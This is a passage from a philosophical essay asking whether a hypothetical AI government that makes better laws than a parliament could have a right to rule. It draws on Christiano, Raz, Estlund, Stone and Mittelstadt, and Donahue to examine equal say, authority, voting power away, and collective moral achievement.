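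Christiano connects this with Mill's idea that even a contest between good ideas and very bad ones can be fruitful. He thinks people still understand justice poorly and have a deep interest in understanding it better. His example is sexual harassment. For a long time, many people didn't see that free-wheeling talk about sex in an office could intimidate and silence the women who worked there. Some of the women may not have understood this clearly either. People took decades to develop the concept and learn about the effects. He argues that even a society sincerely devoted to freedom and equality could have made this mistake, because people can hold good principles without knowing everything about how their behaviour affects others.

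The interest supports a part in discussion more directly than a vote, since the women's arguments would have been just as true coming from people who couldn't vote. A vote helps mainly by giving others a reason to listen. If people only need true beliefs, a good teacher might supply them faster than a discussion among people who know little. But if people also have an interest in working things out for themselves, a teacher can't do that for them.

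An AI government could leave public discussion free, and it might notice patterns of harm before people had a word for them. But if someone had installed such a system in 1950 with the best moral understanding of the time, it might have treated complaints about office talk as trivial. People could have corrected it only if it learned from arguments it was free to ignore.

### Whether these interests outrank others

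The argument also works only if the fundamental interests outweigh most of what people could gain by giving up their say. Mladenović thinks the main point of this part of the argument is that these interests take priority over everyday ones, though he notes that Christiano doesn't explicitly put it that way. The ranking is clearer in Christiano's account of liberal rights, as Ten reports it. Christiano bases these rights on many of the same interests, and he holds that each interest a right protects outweighs any interest that opposes it, including some people's interest in living among others who share their culture.

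Christiano makes these comparisons *pairwise*, comparing one person's loss with one other person's gain. Suppose silencing a preacher would reduce his well-being by 50 units and spare each of a million people one unit of annoyance. Adding up the gains would favour silencing him, but a pairwise comparison weighs his loss of 50 against each person's gain of one, so he keeps his freedom. This is a plausible way to stop a majority from sacrificing someone for a small benefit to each of its members.

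It doesn't settle what a person should give up for her own benefit. An AI government would take away everyone's say but could give everyone better laws, so the same people would lose and gain. Christiano could reply that an interest is fundamental only if a person is very unlikely to fare well without it, so better hospitals couldn't make up for losing it. But most people in history had no vote, and it is hard to believe that almost none of them fared well. His stronger reply is that citizens have no shared way to measure the gain. They would know that they had lost their votes, but they would disagree, each with some bias, about whether the laws had improved enough to make up for the loss.

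## What authority an AI government could have without giving people a say

Even if people gained more from an AI government's laws than they lost by giving up their votes, it would not follow that they had a duty to obey it. If the traffic lights fail at a busy junction and a passer-by starts directing the cars, drivers have good reason to follow her signals, since they would otherwise block one another or crash. But she has no right to their obedience, and a driver who finds a safe way round her does not wrong her. Similarly, an AI government that made just laws might give people good reason to follow them without having a right to be obeyed.

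### The right to rule

Christiano distinguishes several senses in which a state can be legitimate. In the weakest sense, the state is morally justified in forcing people to do certain things, as it is when it stops a murderer, whether or not he has any duty to the state. In a stronger sense, its commands give people duties, though they may owe these duties to one another. In the strongest sense, the state has a *right to rule*, which means that citizens owe obedience to the lawmaker itself because it has decided, even if they think a particular law is mistaken.

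Christiano argues that a democratic assembly has a right to rule because it gives each person an equal say, so anyone who ignores its decisions puts his own judgment above that of his equals. This argument doesn't apply to a state that is just only in its results. In a footnote to his 2004 article, Christiano considers a monarchy that issues just commands. Its subjects have reason to obey each command because it is just, but the monarch has no right to their obedience. Christiano would presumably say the same of a just AI government.

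Suppose 95 of an AI government's 100 laws are just, compared with 80 of a parliament's 100. On Christiano's view, citizens generally owe obedience to all of the parliament's laws, including most of the unjust ones, but they have reason to comply with only the 95 just laws of the AI government. The parliament therefore has the stronger claim to obedience, even though its laws are worse. This resembles a familiar case, in which a householder owes the agreed price to the mediocre builder she hired but not to a brilliant one who repaired her roof without asking.

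But citizens don't know which 95 laws are just. If they obey only the laws that seem just to them, farmers will tend to ignore the limits on fertilizer and landlords the rules on eviction. This would bring back the bias the AI government was meant to remove. Christiano could reply that people often have reason to obey a law because others obey it. If everyone else drives on the left, a driver should too, whoever made the rule, and someone who uses a hospital shouldn't leave his neighbours to pay for it. An AI government could get a lot of obedience from reasons like these, but citizens would owe that obedience to one another. They would have less reason to obey when a law was mistaken and breaking it would harm nobody.

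### When Christiano allows rule without a vote

Christiano accepts that democracy's intrinsic value doesn't settle whether a society ought to have it, but he makes an exception for non-democratic government only in cases of severe injustice. In his 2011 reply to critics, he says that public equality requires basic liberal rights and an economic minimum as well as democracy. An AI government could guarantee the first two and so avoid much of what makes most autocracies terrible. But the test case assumes only that the AI government makes better laws, which wouldn't be enough to justify it in a country with a tolerable parliament.

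Christiano's evidence against autocracy is weaker when applied to AI. He cites research finding that democracies with high participation and real competition protect basic rights better than authoritarian states do. He reasons partly that if a majority may violate a minority's rights, giving power to an even smaller minority is unlikely to help. But an AI system isn't a minority with its own interests to protect, although its makers may be one. The record of kings and generals is therefore weak evidence of how a machine would govern, and nobody has a comparable record for machines. The exception might in principle apply to a democracy that was failing badly, but its citizens would have trouble showing that it did.

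### Raz's view of authority

Joseph Raz's theory in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) is more favourable to AI government. Raz thinks that an authority exists to serve the people it directs. His main condition for authority is that people act better on the reasons they already have by obeying than by deciding for themselves. For example, a driver already has reason not to endanger others, so the speed limit has authority over her if she would drive more safely by obeying it than by guessing a safe speed on each road.

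Raz also thinks that a directive should replace a person's own weighing of the reasons it covers, and an example suggests why. Suppose a woman faces 100 choices about what fairness to others requires. She would get 70 right on her own and 90 right by following the AI government's directives. She decides to follow them except when she feels sure they are wrong, which happens 20 times. If the system is wrong in 5 of those cases and right in the other 15, she corrects 5 mistakes and adds 15 new ones, ending with 80 right. She would do better to follow every directive, unless she could tell which of the 20 were mistaken.

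On this view, human governments have authority over some people and some matters but not others. Raz allows that the state's rules on drug safety may have no authority over an expert pharmacologist, because she knows more than the people who wrote them. If an AI system knew more than every expert, there would be few such exceptions to its authority. Its authority could then extend further than any existing state's, even if it had consulted no one, because Raz's conditions don't require consultation.

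But Raz made a second condition for authority explicit in a 2006 article. The matter must be one where getting the right answer is more important than deciding for oneself. A computer might choose a better husband for someone than she would, but she may still have reason to choose her own. If people should also decide the laws of a shared society for themselves, even an AI that would make better laws has no authority to make them. Raz's second condition doesn't settle whether people should decide laws for themselves. A defender of democracy would have to explain why deciding matters here, and Christiano's interests in being at home and in being recognized as an equal are possible explanations.

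### The scientist in the Nazi laboratory

Christiano thinks an authority can satisfy Raz's main condition and still have no right to rule. One of his counterexamples is a scientist who does best by obeying the orders of a Nazi laboratory. It would be strange to conclude that he owes the laboratory obedience.

How difficult this case is for Raz depends on why obeying is best for the scientist. If the guards will shoot him for disobeying, his reason to obey comes from their threat, and Raz could answer that he meant reasons people have apart from the authority's commands. The case is harder for Raz if the orders help with something the scientist already had reason to do. For example, he may be trying to keep a dangerous disease from spreading, and the laboratory's procedures may be safer than any he could devise. He should then follow them, but if he later escaped, his captors would have no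 grounds to complain that he had betrayed them.

The example shows that useful orders don't by themselves create a duty owed to whoever gives them. But it applies poorly to a just AI government, because the laboratory serves a murderous regime and has no right to give anyone orders. Someone who accepts Raz's theory could add a requirement that an authority's aims be just, which the AI government would meet and the laboratory would not.

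### The factory owner

Christiano's other counterexample avoids this problem. In it, the state regulates a factory owner correctly but ignores his views. Suppose it sets exactly the limit on his chimney's emissions that justice to his neighbours requires. He treats them more fairly by obeying this limit than he would by choosing his own, so the rule meets Raz's main condition. Yet he seems to have a complaint against the state, because it never took his judgment into account.

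His complaint doesn't permit him to poison his neighbours. He should keep to the limit, and the state may well be justified in enforcing it. But he can deny that he owes the state obedience merely because it made the rule. If the state later set the limit too low by mistake, and he could exceed it without harming anyone, he would have less reason to comply than if he had had an equal say in making the rule.

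This example applies much better to AI government, which could regulate everyone correctly and still give their views no authority. But two differences weaken the comparison. The owner's complaint is strongest if the state listens to other people and ignores him, whereas an AI government would put everyone in his position. The AI government might also consider his objections carefully and change the rule when they were good. He could then complain only that he had no power to insist on a hearing.

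Raz's defenders can say that this complaint is about how the state treats the owner and doesn't affect whether its orders bind him, just as a rude doctor's prescription may still be the right one to take. Christiano needs to show that being ignored defeats the state's claim to obedience. He argues that obeying a democratic law means respecting the equal judgment of fellow citizens. If he is right, an AI government's laws lack this basis for obedience even when their results are just. Someone who thinks authority is only a service has no reason to require it.

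### Voting once to hand over power

A defender could try to supply the missing authority by having the people vote for the AI government. Assemblies have given power away before. In 1660 the Danish estates, which represented the nobility, the clergy and the towns, made the crown hereditary. The king soon gained absolute power, which his successors kept until 1848. Suppose everyone in a modern country has an equal vote, and 60 percent vote to install an AI government permanently. If a democratic decision has authority, perhaps this one passes its authority on to the AI government.

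Christiano's limit on majorities counts against this, since an assembly that disenfranchises part of the population undermines its own authority. The political theorist Corey Brettschneider thinks that if democracy has intrinsic value, even an unjust democratic decision should keep some weight, though its injustice may outweigh it. Christiano disagrees, holding that an assembly's decision has no authority left to weigh when it clearly violates public equality. A large majority would therefore make no difference. He does think something is lost when a court has to step in, because it would have been better for the assembly to make a just decision itself.

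Christiano's argument works most clearly when some people lose the vote and others keep it. If an assembly disenfranchises tenants, it publicly ranks them below owners. A vote to install an AI government disenfranchises owners and tenants alike, so it ranks neither group above the other. To show that this vote is wrong, Christiano also needs the premise that each person has a claim to *some* say, not just to as much say as anyone else. His view that equality means equality at the highest available level would supply this premise, but Estlund rejects it. The three interests offer better support, because people have reason to want protection from bias and a part in shaping their world even if nobody else has them.

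This premise isn't enough, since people can often give up what they have a claim to. Someone with a right to a pension, for example, can sign it over to her brother. So Christiano also needs to say that a majority can't give up other people's say for them. The 40 percent who voted against the AI government lost a fair vote, but they didn't give up their say. If they had lost a vote on taxes, they could vote on taxes again next year, but losing this vote would leave them without a say in later decisions.

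A unanimous vote would remove their complaint, but not the complaint of people who were too young to vote or not yet born. Writing about kings in *The Social Contract*, Rousseau argued that even if a man could give himself away, he couldn't give away his children. In a country where everyone votes from 18 and dies at 80, and each age group is the same size, half of the adults 31 years later would never have voted on the AI government, and after 62 years none of them would have. If only 60 percent of each age group had voted for it, those supporters would be a minority of adults in less than 11 years.

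Constitutions also bind people who never voted for them. Germany's forbids amendments that would abolish democracy, so Germans today can't lawfully amend it to install an AI government. But this restriction leaves later generations the power to make nearly all their own laws. The handover takes that power away, so it is more like a constitution that forbids all future elections.

Estlund gives a reason to be careful about saying that a people who hand over power have sold themselves into slavery. If the right against slavery were a right to be subject only to one's own will, he says, it would rule out democracy too, since people who lose a vote are subject to a will that isn't theirs. So the complaint against a permanent handover has to be that people can never again take part in deciding, not simply that they are ruled against their will.

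*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* makes this point in terms of *conditional authorization*. People who are roughly equals can give someone authority on conditions and withdraw it. The article argues that their authorization would become unconditional if they gave it to a system they considered superintelligent, because nobody would seem qualified to resist its judgment. If this is right, a clause allowing people to vote the system out might not protect them, because they might never trust themselves to use it. That would be less of a worry if the system only did better on average and people could point to its mistakes.

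### Equal influence over automated power

Most automated systems have much less power than an AI government would, but philosophers have raised the same question about them. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, discuss systems that help to decide who gets a loan, a job or bail. They define power as the ability to unilaterally make decisions that affect other people's interests, and they ask what could reconcile such power with the freedom and equality of the people under it. They object that researchers often ask whether a system is fair or accurate before asking whether anyone was entitled to use it. For example, a magistrate is entitled to decide whether a defendant gets bail, but an ordinary member of the public is not, even one who would decide better.

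Following Lazar, they separate the question of who may exercise power from the questions of how they should exercise it and for what ends. The AI government in the test case would do very well on ends, and it could also exercise power well by giving reasons and hearing appeals. But neither would establish that it may exercise power in the first place.

Stone and Mittelstadt consider consent, public reason and democratic authorization as possible ways to legitimate power, and are cautiously optimistic about the last. They argue that it gives people equal influence over power that would otherwise be unilateral. This is close to Christiano's view, since both make legitimacy depend on how people share power rather than on how good the decisions are. But Stone and Mittelstadt apply the idea more flexibly. They think that different kinds of power need different kinds of legitimation, and that a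 company may already have the authority it needs under an elected government's laws. An AI government would have no such laws to authorize it once it made all the laws itself.

Equal influence faces the same difficulty as Christiano's argument about disenfranchisement, because people would have equal influence if none of them had any. Stone and Mittelstadt may be able to answer this more easily, since they want to reconcile power with freedom as well as equality, and people who are equally powerless need not be free. But they would have to explain why freedom requires a share in making the laws and not just good laws that leave people alone.

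They also hold that a change in the parties to a power relation, or in the kind of power involved, creates a new relation that needs its own legitimation. Their example is COMPAS, a program that estimates the risk posed by defendants awaiting trial. It gave its maker, Northpointe, influence over detention that had previously belonged to the state. If the principle also covers changes among the people subject to power, each generation would have to authorize an AI government again. One vote could then legitimate it only for those who took part, and perhaps only until the system acquired powers they hadn't considered.

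In the meantime, people might stop asking the question. Stone and Mittelstadt point out that people become less willing to reconsider whether an institution is legitimate as it becomes part of daily life. After 50 years of good hospitals and punctual trains, nearly everyone might believe that the AI government had a right to rule. That belief would make them easier to govern, but it wouldn't show that they were correct.

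### Collective moral achievement

In *AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy* (2025), Sean Donahue, a philosopher at the Australian National University, considers rule by an AI that is more likely to make correct decisions than any person or group of people. He argues that the most popular objections to epistocracy don't apply to this kind of rule, and he thinks defenders of democracy have been relying on the wrong objections.

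The usual objections to rule by experts lose some of their force against an AI government, since a machine has no class to favour and ranks no citizen above another. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025), which discusses who should choose the values that AI systems follow, separates instrumental objections to expert rule, such as that it would worsen inequality, from non-instrumental ones, such as that it imposes values on people or dominates them. The test case is defined so that most of the instrumental objections don't apply. The non-instrumental ones are harder to dismiss, and so is the worry that the machine's makers share some hidden bias, so the usual objections may not fail as completely as Donahue suggests.

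Donahue's own objection is that no form of epistocracy gives a people an adequate chance to develop a record of meaningful moral achievement. He means the people as a whole, not its individual members. For example, Ireland treated sex between men as a crime until 1993, but in 2015, 62 percent of Irish voters chose to allow same-sex marriage. Many of them had changed their minds, often after talking with gay friends and relatives. An AI government might have passed the same law in 1980. Gay couples would have been much better off, but the law would not have been an achievement of the Irish people.

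The couples who had to wait would have good reason to dislike this objection. A people can achieve moral progress only if it starts with some injustice or faces a hard choice, and the victims suffer while it learns. It would be grotesque to prolong an injustice so that the majority could later take credit for ending it. Donahue's objection is more plausible if a people needs only a real chance to do right, and if its mistakes along the way aren't too terrible. Christiano's exception for severe injustice would also be a sensible limit here.

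People under an AI government could still achieve some things together. They could take in refugees, stop eating cruelly produced food or raise money for famine relief in another country. They might even regard the vote to install a just ruler as a moral achievement, but that would be only one decision. The AI government would then make the decisions that bind everyone, including many of a people's hardest moral choices. Whether the remaining opportunities would be adequate depends on how much of a people's moral life takes place through its laws.

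Achievement resembles the interest in being at home, if being at home means shaping the shared world, because in both cases it matters that people did something themselves, and a ruler can't do that for them. But people can shape their world badly, so achievement also requires success by some further standard. A majority that builds a cruel prison system has shaped its society and may feel at home there, but it has achieved nothing moral.

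Another difference is that being at home is an interest of each person, while a moral record belongs to the people as a group. An outvoted citizen or a newcomer may not be at home even in a country with an admirable history. An Irish voter who opposed same-sex marriage belongs to a people that adopted it, though he may not feel more at home as a result. For these reasons, collective achievement seems to be a fourth value, or at least one that the interest in being at home doesn't fully cover. Christiano might find room for it elsewhere in his theory, since he thinks people fare well partly by recognizing and creating value, and they can do some of this only together.

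If the value Donahue describes were added to Christiano's three interests, it would support self-government more than it would support equal votes. When Parliament abolished the British slave trade in 1807, few men and no women could vote in parliamentary elections. Hundreds of thousands of people had signed petitions against the trade, and many had stopped buying sugar grown by slaves. Abolition was arguably an achievement of the British people, even though they had a very unequal say in it. A country where graduates had two votes each could also build up a record of such achievements, so people who don't believe in an equal say could still accept Donahue's argument as a reason to refuse an AI government.
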